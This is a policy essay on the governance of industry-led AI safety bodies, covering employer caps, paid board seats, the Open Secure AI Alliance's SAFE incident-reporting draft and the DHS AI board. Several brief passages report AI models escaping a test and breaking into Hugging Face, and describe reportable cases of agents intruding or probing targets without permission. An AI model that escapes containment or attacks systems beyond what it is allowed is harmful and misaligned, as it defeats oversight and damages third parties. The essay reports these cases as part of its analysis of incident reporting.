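At the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, people take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. The foundation relies on this principle instead of a numerical limit on each employer's seats. People earn authority through their work on a project and keep it when they change jobs. The foundation's members, who elect its board, are also individuals. Companies can sponsor the foundation but do not get a seat in return.

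Apache lets several employees of one company serve on the same project committee. This avoids arguments over subsidiaries, and a takeover does not force anyone to resign, but other members have to judge whether those employees are putting the project first. Apache's board can intervene when a company controls a project, and contributors usually have a public record of technical decisions to point to. A cap is safer for a new council on AI safety, because the council would have no such record and its members might barely know one another.

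### Paid seats at the Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other projects, sells memberships to companies. The more expensive memberships include seats on a governing board that controls the budget, while a separate committee oversees the technical work. Two of its projects, OpenSSF and the Confidential Computing Consortium, show how much this model can vary. OpenSSF's rules are in its *Participation Agreement*. The Consortium is a group of companies developing ways to protect data while computers process it, and its terms are in the Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*.

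| | OpenSSF | Confidential Computing Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Premier fee per year | $250,000 | $60,000, for at least two years |
| What a Premier member gets | One board seat | One board seat and one technical seat |
| General fee per year, by number of employees | $5,000 to $50,000 | $5,000 to $30,000, with a free first year for new startups |
| Board seats for General members | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to four |
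| Nonprofits and public bodies | Free; the board elects one to a seat | Free; no vote on the board |
| Technical council | Contributors elect six, the board appoints three | Premier members appoint everyone |
| Related companies | Two votes at most | A member and its subsidiaries count as one member |

Companies must also join the Linux Foundation itself, which costs between $5,000 and $500,000 a year. A startup with 50 employees could join OpenSSF for $10,000 in total. It would share up to three representatives with all the other General members, while a large company spending at least 25 times as much would have its own seat.

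The consortium's technical council is separate from its board in name, but the same Premier members choose both. The developers who write the code can observe the council's meetings but can't vote. OpenSSF gives contributors more say by letting them elect two-thirds of its technical council and one board member, the Security Community Individual Representative. The council's chair also sits on the board.

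OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 20 board members. Three represented General members, one from the Rust Foundation represented nonprofits, and contributors had elected one, a professor at New York University. The other 15 came from companies such as Google, Apple, Huawei and JPMorgan Chase. Under the charter, those should be Premier seats, which together can outvote the rest of the board 15 to 5.

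Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub each had a board seat, as did IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. The charter treats companies as related if one owns more than 50% of the other or a third party owns more than 50% of both. Related companies can cast at most two votes between them, so a corporate group can double its vote by paying for a second Premier membership, for another $250,000 at list price.

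The limit can take a vote away from a representative whom contributors helped to choose. Under the charter, the technical council chair's seat on the board becomes non-voting if it would give a corporate group a third vote. In 2025 the chair was Zach Steindler, a GitHub employee whom contributors had elected. Microsoft and GitHub, which belong to the same group, already had two votes from the seats they paid for, so Steindler's seat should have carried none. A fairer rule would take the vote away from a purchased seat first.

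The charter also limits related companies to two voting representatives in total on the technical council. In 2025 three of its nine members came from Microsoft and GitHub, and the OpenSSF membership list does not show whether one of them lacked a vote. By 2026 the number had fallen to two, according to OpenSSF. A council can prevent such doubt by marking non-voting members in its public list.

Elections have not brought volunteers onto that council, whose nine members all worked for companies in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The phrase "community-elected" on such a list therefore does not guarantee that independent developers are represented, so it helps to check the members' employers.

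Under both charters, when a foundation or trade association is a member, its rights extend to its own employees but not to its members or sponsors, unless the board makes an exception. This clause is worth copying, and the EU's expert-group rules have no equivalent.

### The Linux Foundation's individual members in 2016

Until January 2016, anyone could pay the Linux Foundation $99 a year and help elect two of its 16 directors. Platinum members elected ten, Gold members three and Silver members one, according to Fossbytes' *Why Is Linux Foundation’s Latest Change A Bad News For Linux*. On 15 January, the foundation removed the clause that let individuals vote, as Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board* reported.

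Matthew Garrett, a well-known Linux developer, noticed the change and suspected that the foundation wanted to keep Karen Sandler off the board, according to LWN's *Garrett* (2016). Sandler ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that was funding a lawsuit over Linux's licence against VMware, a Linux Foundation member. She had announced the previous September that she would stand for the board. In *I'm Running for the Linux Foundation Board of Directors*, Sandler (2016) had described the elected seats as giving individuals "a minority voice".

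The Linux Foundation replied that the same directors were staying and that the ratio of corporate to community directors had not changed. Its board had voted to keep the two individual directors, Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee, and the foundation said it was changing how it recruited community directors to match other leading organisations. Its executive director, Jim Zemlin, also pointed to Grant Likely, a director chosen by Linux kernel developers. Datamation's *Is the Linux community under-represented in the Linux Foundation?* judged that Zemlin's reply did little to disprove Garrett's account, but called Garrett's wording rash.

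The foundation's reply addressed who sat on the board, but the complaint was about who chose them. Within a year, in November 2016, the Linux Foundation replaced Augustin and Garbee with two appointees, Erica Brescia of the software company Bitnami and Nithya Ruff of the storage company Western Digital. They may have served the community well, but individual members had no vote on them. Companies kept their vote, and in February 2026 the Gold members elected directors from Panasonic Automotive Systems and Toshiba, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Sandler's candidacy may have caused the change, as Garrett suspected, but the main evidence for this is the timing.

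A council can protect its community seats by requiring the consent of the people who hold them before the seats can be abolished. Node.js has a weaker protection, because its committee can't change its own charter without approval from a council that covers all its foundation's projects. OpenSSF's board can amend the foundation's charter by a simple majority if the Linux Foundation agrees. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) required the technical council to meet in public except in special circumstances, but the May 2024 version dropped that requirement. The technical council still publishes minutes and recordings, but it could stop without breaking the charter.

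### How the Open Source Initiative defined open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not sell board seats, but it still faced a dispute over who had a say in its definition of open-source AI. In 2024 it recruited volunteers for four working groups to write the definition. Each group examined one system: Meta's Llama 2, the language models BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, a library for analysing images. OSI looked for people from different regions and backgrounds, and some members worked for the systems' developers. Members voted on whether people needed each part of a system, such as its code, weights or training data, in order to use, study, modify and share it.

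Many free-software developers objected that the resulting definition can accept a description of the training data instead of the data itself, which people need to fully study or rebuild a model. OSI answered that the law prevents developers from sharing some data, such as medical records, and that very few systems would meet a stricter rule. Meta, by contrast, objected because the definition excluded its Llama models. Complaints from both sides suggest that no single company dictated the result, but they don't show that the working groups represented open-source developers in general.

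The argument continued in OSI's 2025 board election. Individual members elect four of the board's 12 directors, affiliated organisations elect four, and the board appoints the other four, according to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*. Individual members cast 159 ballots, 11 of them empty. OSI then left three candidates out of the final count, including Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana, whom it excluded because they had not signed its current board agreement. Kuhn and Fontana had campaigned together for reform and were critics of the AI definition.

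An organisation can reasonably ask its directors to accept common rules. But if it leaves critical candidates out of the count, nobody can tell how much support they had, and members who voted for them have wasted a choice. OSI later acknowledged that supporters wanted better ways to give feedback on its decisions, and called its elections "a poor vehicle for this kind of communication". It also heard from members who did not understand the voting system. Before nominations open, a council that elects any of its members should publish the agreement they must sign, and it should decide who is eligible before anyone votes.

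### Several companies with one interest

An employer cap prevents one company from taking over a committee, but not several companies with a shared interest. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. With two seats each on a seven-seat committee, they would hold six, enough to pass any motion and, under the Kubernetes rules, to remove the seventh member. Even with a cap of one seat per company, seven companies that signed the 2026 letter on open weights could fill the committee. A cap alone would change very little in a company alliance such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founders are already different companies.

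Ownership rules don't solve this either. Under OpenSSF's definition, Hugging Face would count as unrelated to Google, Amazon and Nvidia, because none of these investors owns more than half of it. Rust's broader test might connect Hugging Face to an investor with a large stake, but not two chip companies whose only link is that both earn more when more people run open models.

Some communities also divide seats by type of organisation. The encryption library OpenSSL has technical advisory committees whose members represent six groups: academics, committers (developers who can change the code), distributions (projects that package the software for users), individuals, large companies and small companies. OpenSSL's *Technical Advisory Committees Election Results* (2025) describes members as representing the interests of their own group. Large companies therefore compete with one another for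 their places and can't take those of academics or individuals. The Rust Commercial Network, a group for companies that use Rust, has a much narrower mix. Its *RCN Governance* allows only one steering committee member per company, but it divides the voting seats among tiers of Rust Foundation membership and gives the Rust project's developers only an advisory seat.

For a seven-seat council on open-source AI, a sensible starting point would be at most one seat per corporate group and three in total for companies that develop, host or sell AI models or the chips that run them. A recommendation would need four votes, so the company members couldn't pass one on their own, while the other four members could if they all agreed. The three-seat limit should also cover people who depend on these companies for a large part of their income, including through grants and sponsorship. Otherwise a company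 could gain a fourth vote through an academic or a foundation.

Such a limit requires someone to classify the members, and companies will dispute the results. It can also group firms that disagree, such as a closed-model developer and a chipmaker. Three seats are enough to include both and a smaller developer of open models, but not to represent every position in the industry. The council can hear the other positions from witnesses. It would also need a rule for moving from consensus to a vote, so that one member cannot block a text.

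## Choosing a host and funding when companies found the body themselves

Companies that found a council usually pay for it, lend it staff and write its first documents, so they keep much of their influence even if each company's seats are limited. They can give up part of this control to a host foundation, a nonprofit that holds the council's name, money and legal agreements. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to such a host in September 2026, five weeks after Nvidia launched the alliance.

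### The launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026 with about 35 partners to develop open tools for defending software and AI agents, which are programs that let a model take actions by itself. *Security Leaders Weigh in on Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sutherland, 2026) notes that the launch came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* instead connects the launch with the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that came close to the best closed models. The two accounts are compatible, because Hugging Face had needed open models to analyse the attack at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about such models.

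StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches with 35 Members* lists founders from cloud computing, cybersecurity and business software, along with a few model developers such as Mistral and SpaceXAI. All are companies except the Linux Foundation and vLLM, an open-source project for running models. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub joined, as did IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join, and the list includes no Chinese developer, although Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

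The Open Secure AI Alliance intends to give advice, although no government set it up. Its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites members to "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators". NVIDIA argued in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions, guardrails and logs, and "not just on whether model weights are open or closed". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because closed models carried it out after escaping from a test. But the argument draws attention away from the decision to release weights, and NVIDIA benefits from such releases.

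The alliance's members also supply its tools. Microsoft contributed a system of AI agents that search for software bugs, and Hugging Face contributed its file format for model weights, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). If the alliance later advises governments on which security tools work well, its members will have made some of the tools it assesses.

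### The proposal for sharing incident reports

On 4 August the alliance published its first proposal, a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would report AI incidents confidentially, and SAFE would look for repeated failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that those five companies led the work.

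Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which members would have to report any case in which an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. A belief that the target was a simulation would not exempt a case from reporting. Members would also report some near misses and keep evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, report to SAFE within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they would have 72 hours to notify customers whose data had leaked.

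Most of this evidence would come from whoever runs the agent, so a developer should not need to monitor everyone who downloads its model. That avoids the main complaint about the reporting rule in SB 1047. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software that lets a model act, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The deadlines could still be hard on small projects, because a volunteer who joined SAFE and ran a public demonstration of a model would have the same four business days as Microsoft.

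The drafters had relevant experience, since Hugging Face had just investigated an attack by AI agents and CrowdStrike investigates intrusions for its customers. They also have a commercial interest in the recommendations. For example, the draft suggests blocking an agent's outgoing network connections by default, and Cisco sells products that can do this. Although the draft treats open and closed systems alike, the three big closed-model developers outside the alliance could comment on it but had not helped write it.

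According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, SAFE's proposed members include model developers, companies that use AI, cloud and hosting providers, operators of critical infrastructure, independent security researchers, and government and standards organisations. Volunteer maintainers might qualify as model developers, but no category covers consumer groups or other civil society organisations. Axios reported that government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". This would protect SAFE from officials who wanted to steer its findings, but officials who thought a recommendation too weak could only object.

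The draft proposes independent governance in which no single vendor or industry segment controls the findings. This goes further than an employer cap and would require SAFE to define the segments and decide who chooses their representatives. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* lists a governance structure among the things SAFE lacks.

Nvidia and the Linux Foundation cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. Pilots report to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA waives penalties for qualifying reports. TinyFish points out that SAFE has no independent organisation to hold the reports and no legal protection for companies that file them. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there was "very little pushback". But companies that want to join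 are the least likely to object, and a company with many incidents to report has more reason to stay away.

### What the Linux Foundation took over

At the launch, at least one technology commentator had said the project needed a neutral home. On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, and Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reported that Nvidia was stepping back so no single vendor would steer it. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the Linux Foundation had been a founding partner and had already published the call for comments on SAFE.

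| Matter | Who usually controls it under a host | The alliance in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name and website | The host | The Linux Foundation's copyright notice and trademark policy apply |
| Membership agreement | The host and the body's board | New members enrol through the Linux Foundation |
| Money | The host holds it, and the board decides how to spend it | The website gives no fees or budget |
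| Staff and tools | The companies that supply them | Nvidia, Microsoft and others contribute their own |
| First drafts | Whoever has time to write them | Five companies led the SAFE draft before the move |
| Votes | Whoever the charter names | The website gives no charter, list of directors or voting rules |

Control of the name and money matters most when a founder falls out with the other members. With a host, Nvidia should not be able to close the alliance or take its name if the others want to continue. A host also lets competitors contribute code without handing it to a rival. Day to day, though, the companies that lend engineers and write drafts have more influence over what the alliance recommends, and changing the host does not affect that.

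The website describes the alliance as open to "industry, researchers, and government partners", and anyone can comment on the SAFE draft on GitHub. But the alliance has not published a charter, so outsiders cannot tell who decides which comments to accept, who approves its advice to governments, or whether academics, volunteers and civil society groups can vote on either. It will probably follow other Linux Foundation projects such as OpenSSF, where anyone can join the technical work but a board consisting mostly of paying companies controls the funds. If it does, academics and volunteers will be able to write tools and comment on drafts, while companies vote on the budget. A university or nonprofit should ask to see the charter before it endorses the alliance.

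The Linux Foundation is neutral between vendors, but it publicly supports open weights. It signed the July letter against early restrictions on open models, and it marked the alliance's launch with the article *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). This host might satisfy a company worried about Nvidia's control, but not a critic of open release.

The three absent developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, already work with the Linux Foundation. They back Akrites, its initiative to defend critical open-source software, as do Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Techzine. The lack of a neutral host therefore probably didn't keep the three out of the alliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the reason was the danger that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, The Stack reported, and moving the alliance does not reduce that danger.

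### The AI Alliance's charity and trade association

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI, set up two linked nonprofits instead of joining a host. One is a charity that coordinates research and education, and the other is a trade association that handles lobbying and commercial standards. US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby. A trade association can lobby freely, but its members cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for it.

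This split could keep safety research apart from lobbying. The charity's first board had co-chairs from IBM and Meta, according to TechIntelPro's *AI Alliance Establishes Non-Profit Entities for Open-Source AI Growth*. By November 2026, AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed five people for the charity, none of them from IBM or Meta. Three ran or chaired smaller technology companies, and two came from the nonprofits MLCommons and Common Crawl. The page listed nobody for the trade association's board.

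However, the two halves share a steering committee that advises on strategy and a team that runs their programmes. The team's lead for Europe works from IBM Research in Zurich, so IBM apparently still supplies staff.

The AI Alliance gives members more influence over policy the more they contribute. Platinum members of its trade association get a seat on the policy steering committee, and Gold members can vote for the committee. Silver members, startups and "industry-aligned non-profits" get benefits such as working groups and events, but no vote. The association warns of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models" and promises to counter it. It is open about this purpose, but it has already decided the question a government would want advice about. Officials who consult the AI Alliance about safety should approach its charity rather than the trade association,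 and ask who paid for the work.

The AI Alliance's boards also make some decisions about safety. Under its governance rules, models that the alliance manages itself use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, but a board can approve different terms if there is "a particular concern about safe use". Some of these projects belong to the charity and others to the trade association, so the board of a lobbying organisation could end up judging whether a model is safe to release on standard terms.

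The same rules keep confidential information out of projects, partly to comply with competition law. SAFE could not exclude such information, because companies would send it details of their security failures. Its host would need staff who could read those reports without passing them to the companies' competitors.

### The Agentic AI Foundation and the Coalition for Secure AI

The Linux Foundation also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation. It began in December 2025 with software from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, according to TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)*. The best-known piece is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. The Agentic AI Foundation says it wants such projects to develop without "the proprietary control of a few companies".

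Its board seats are less open. Eight Platinum members each have a guaranteed seat, for a fee of $350,000. They can influence the foundation's strategy, its budget and the approval of new technical projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*. A Gold member pays $200,000 for the right to nominate someone for a shared seat. At least 22 companies joined as Gold members in the first half of 2026. At list prices, their fees come to $4.4 million, compared with $2.8 million from the eight Platinum members. The Platinum members have more power because they joined first, not because they pay for most of the budget. No Platinum places remain, so a developer of open models that applied today could not buy a guaranteed seat, however many people used its models.

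Nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join the Agentic AI Foundation free as Associates if it approves them. They can propose working groups but have no vote and no seat on the board. In February 2026 the foundation chose David Nalley of Amazon Web Services as the board's chair (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Other bodies could copy one rule from the foundation's fee schedule. The foundation counts the employees of a company's ultimate parent, so a large corporation cannot pay the startup rate through a small subsidiary.

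The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), part of the standards organisation OASIS Open, includes companies from both sides of the argument over open weights. When it started in July 2024, its sponsors included Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM as well as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Neowin's *Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and others form Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*. A governing board manages the technical agenda, and academics can sit on the technical steering committee. Non-sponsors can also contribute to the technical work, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro*.

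CoSAI writes practical guidance, such as security checklists and designs for safer agents. Its rival members can probably agree on this work because it does not require them to decide whether anyone should release weights. Some of its subjects also matter more to closed developers. Model theft, for instance, hardly threatens a company that publishes its weights. Developers of open models can contribute to CoSAI, but they have no reserved seat and little opportunity to discuss release.

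### The standards body that three closed-model developers plan

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In July, The Information's *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reported on a similar idea from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The three companies and Microsoft already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that identifies good safety practices and supports the development of standards. The new body would presumably set standards itself.

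All three planners sell mainly closed models, so whether open-model developers are represented depends on whom the planners invite. It also depends on how "frontier" is defined. If the term covers only the most capable models, most open ones might fall outside it at first. But the best open-weight models are only several months behind, so they could soon reach the same level of ability, and their developers would then face standards they had no part in writing.

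A standard that required developers to monitor every user or recall a faulty version would favour closed models, even if its drafters cared only about safety. Developers could also find it hard to avoid, because customers and lawmakers often refer to voluntary standards. The founders could prevent much of this by giving open-weight developers votes before anyone drafts the first standard, and by writing separate tests for models that their developers cannot withdraw.

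### When companies can reasonably lead

Companies can set up a body quickly. The alliance published the SAFE draft eight days after launching, while the European Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members of its AI advisory forum. Companies also hold the logs and run the systems that most safety advice would change. The Linux Foundation says competitors need a neutral place to build the security tools they all use.

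Critics object to what membership costs and to who is missing. Lwin (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Hugging Face join 30 others*, quotes Amanda Brock, head of the open-technology organisation OpenUK: "A more global and geographically-inclusive approach is needed." The founders on StorageReview's list include SAP, Siemens, Nokia and Mistral from Europe and two South Korean companies, but none from China, Africa or Latin America, so the criticism applies better to those regions.

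On a web-standards mailing list, Melvin Carvalho wrote that the Agentic AI Foundation looked like "a pay for access model". In the same exchange, Cornejo (*Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025) pointed to similar fees at other organisations and said these mostly paid the salaries of administrators and managers. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a fee may cover real costs and still buy a vote that a university cannot get.

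Whether companies should lead depends largely on who suffers if the advice is wrong. If SAFE recommended a poor way to contain agents, its own members would be among the victims, and they could correct the recommendation. Bad advice on releasing weights could harm people unconnected to the council, and nobody could reverse the release. Unnecessary restrictions would burden researchers and startups. Companies can reasonably run an incident exchange themselves if someone independent holds the reports, but a council that advises on releasing weights needs voting members from outside the industry.

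### Who pays, and what the council then depends on

A funder can influence a council without holding a seat, because the staff know they will need its money next year. Company fees are the easiest money for an industry body to raise. They create little dependence on any one company when many pay similar amounts, but a great deal when one founding company covers most of the cost.

Companies can also give grants for specific work. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, part of which will help maintainers deal with a growing number of AI-generated security reports. Grants like these may help volunteers more than a free membership would, but the donor chooses which problem to fund.

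Public money frees a council from depending on companies for funding but exposes it to politics. California's legislators, for example, dropped the proposed open-source AI committee from SB 1047 before passing the bill. The FAA pays for the aviation reporting system, but NASA runs it and holds the reports. A government could fund SAFE in the same way without seeing what companies submit. The alliance wants policymakers to support shared investment in tools for testing AI, according to Converge Digest's *Open Secure AI Alliance Targets Secure AI Agents*.

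Charitable donors have no products to protect, but they often have opinions about open release, and some still own shares in the technology companies that made them rich. Gifts of computing need particular care. The AI Alliance hopes to raise more than $100 million for open AI, plus donated computing equal to 10,000 AI chips running for a year. Few organisations besides chip and cloud companies could donate that much computing, and those companies benefit when more people run models.

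| Source of support | What the council depends on | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Company fees | Enough members continuing to pay | Separate fees from votes, and limit the share from any one corporate group |
| Company grants | The donor's interest in one subject | Let the council choose the projects, and take several years' money in advance |
| Staff and computing from members | The employers who supply them | Publish the supplier and the value, and employ an independent editor |
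| Government budget | The next budget or election | Set the funding in law for several years, and let an independent body run the council |
| Compulsory fees from developers | The legislature that releases the money | Put the council's share in the founding law |
| Philanthropy | The donor's opinions and investments | Find donors who disagree with one another, and publish their holdings in AI companies |

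Suppose a council costs $1 million a year. Ten unrelated companies pay $60,000 each, and a government and two charities provide the other $400,000. If one company leaves after advice it dislikes, the council loses 6% of its income and can cover the loss from a small reserve. If a single founder had paid all $600,000, its departure would have left the council unable to pay for most of its work.

The council should spend some of this money on work that companies would otherwise do for it. Its own editor should write the first drafts, and the council should pay volunteers a daily fee to read them, since company employees already read them on paid time.

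## Checking whether large firms dominate a council

Anyone can use public records to check whether large firms dominate a sitting council, but one kind of record is not enough. A membership list shows the share of seats that companies hold, not who wrote the first draft, whose laboratory runs on a company's servers or who called the minister between meetings.

### An audit in five steps

| Step | Where to look | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
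|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count seats by employer and by interest | The official list, with its date | Whether companies have enough seats to pass or block advice | Whether they acted together |
| 2. Add funding ties | Investment announcements, donor lists, members' declarations | That members with different employers depend on the same company | That the money changed anyone's opinion |
| 3. Find out who chairs, drafts and attends | Agendas, minutes, successive drafts | Who had the opportunity to shape the text | What members agreed in private |
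| 4. Compare the advice with members' earlier positions | Testimony, consultation responses, open letters | Whose wishes the advice matches | Why it matches, since those members may have been right |
| 5. Look for influence outside the meetings | Lobbying registers, officials' diaries, information requests | That companies had other ways to reach officials | How much those contacts mattered |

The first step requires judgement because the auditor has to group the members again for each question, such as whether governments should restrict open weights, and decide whether to count government officials in the total. Two people should classify the members separately and publish the cases where they disagreed.

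Political scientists have carried out the fourth step on a large scale. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which Tran and colleagues cite, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the final texts. Agencies tended to change their rules as business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do so for other groups. A researcher could compare a council's drafts with its members' comments in the same way.

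### Counting the Homeland Security board

The US Department of Homeland Security announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024. The board was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to the press release in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, explained in The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* that this covered 16 sectors, including energy, finance and food.

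The names attracted more attention than the task. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*, led with the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Federal News Network published the department's list of members, who fall into five groups:

| Group | Members | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft, Adobe, Alphabet, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and AMD | 10 | 45% |
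| Other companies | Heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman | 3 | 14% |
| Civil society | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) | 4 | 18% |
| Universities and think tanks | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) | 2 | 9% |
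| Government | The mayor of Seattle, the governor of Maryland and the president's science adviser | 3 | 14% |

Companies held 13 of the 22 seats, or 59%. Technology companies alone held 10, which is 45% of all the seats but a 53% majority if the three government members are left out. It is better to give both of these figures, since a critic or a defender of the board could accurately quote just one.

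No company had more than one seat, so the board would have met every employer cap used by the open-source projects. But investments connected several of the companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Amazon and Google had both put billions of dollars into Anthropic. Those five companies held 23% of the seats. Nvidia and AMD sold chips to most of the others.

The nonprofit members also had industry ties, since the Center for Democracy and Technology and Brookings both accept donations from large technology companies. Counting their two seats with the technology companies' ten would produce a majority, but it would misrepresent the two nonprofits. A month before the board's launch, the Center had joined Mozilla in a public letter defending the benefits of open models, which was not the position that would most have helped OpenAI or Anthropic. A funding tie is a reason to check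 what a member has said, and in this case the record is reassuring.

Classifications also go out of date. Li co-founded a startup, World Labs, in 2024, and its early investors included the venture arms of Nvidia and AMD. Adam Selipsky, who held the Amazon seat, left the company in June. An auditor who used the April list in November would have misclassified at least these two members.

### The missing open-model developers

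Supporters of open models objected that the board included the leading sellers of closed models, who had a commercial reason to advise against open ones. No member represented volunteer maintainers or a company whose main AI business was releasing weights. Meta was absent because Mayorkas had excluded social media companies.

That decision may have made sense for a board about infrastructure. Airlines and power companies need little advice from a social network, and Mayorkas said the members he chose understood that their mission was not business development. But the decision was based on whether companies ran social networks, which had little to do with their AI models. Meta had released Llama 3, then among the strongest open-weight models, eight days before the announcement. Elon Musk, who owned the social network X, also ran xAI, which had published the weights of Grok-1 in March.

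Several members' firms also released open models, which weakens the objection on the question of restricting open weights. Google had published its Gemma models in February, and Microsoft had published its Phi-3 models three days before the announcement. IBM had founded the AI Alliance with Meta, and the two chipmakers had no reason to want fewer models in use. Among the large developers of language models, only OpenAI and Anthropic, which held two of the 22 seats, clearly depended on closed models alone.

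The executives' earlier positions give the critics some support. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that the government license models above a certain level of ability, while leaving smaller companies and open-source projects alone. Two months later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators that open release was heading down a dangerous path as models grew larger. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines those hearings as a series. If the board had later recommended licensing or limits on open release, an auditor would have had reason to investigate the match with these positions.

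### What the board published and how it ended

In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. In its summary, the department asked developers to design systems securely, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, test for bias and failures, and support independent assessment of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. In those recommendations, it neither singled out open-weight models nor asked developers to stop releasing them.

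Some of the advice was still easier for closed developers to follow. Under the framework, cloud providers should monitor for anomalous activity and give people a way to report it, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot monitor its users. That difference comes from the technology, so it is poor evidence that closed developers shaped the text.

The framework therefore counts against the specific prediction that closed-model firms would use the board to restrict open rivals. It doesn't rule out industry domination of the board, because companies could also have used their seats to keep the advice voluntary. But the advice may have been voluntary because the department had no general power to regulate AI developers, in which case even a board full of their critics would probably have produced only recommendations.

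The third step gives no clear answer either. Mayorkas convened the first meeting in May 2024, and his department published the framework, so officials had formal control of the text. A chief executive may also have spent little time on it. Only the drafts and related correspondence would show whether company staff supplied particular paragraphs.

The board appears to have used the Department of Homeland Security's exemption from the federal rules on balance and open meetings. In his October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the secretary to create the board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which provides that exemption. The department only had to publish a notice of the board's purpose and membership, which it did in *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). Anyone who thought the membership lopsided would have had little basis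 for a lawsuit and far fewer records to check than a committee with public minutes would provide.

Companies held 59% of the board's seats but could not prevent it from ending after nine months. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees.

### The science council of 2026

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the White House on science policy in general. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named the council's first 13 members on 25 March. Nextgov's *Trump names CEOs, nuclear fusion founders and Nobel laureate* (2026) reported that they include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc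 Andreessen.

Twelve of the 13 members (92%) come from business. Eight (62%) have an obvious stake in AI models, chips or computing. These are the six just named, plus Oracle's executive chairman, Larry Ellison, and its vice chair, Safra Catz. Oracle is the only company with two seats. The other business members are the heads of two nuclear power companies, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and David Friedberg, who used to run an agricultural technology firm.

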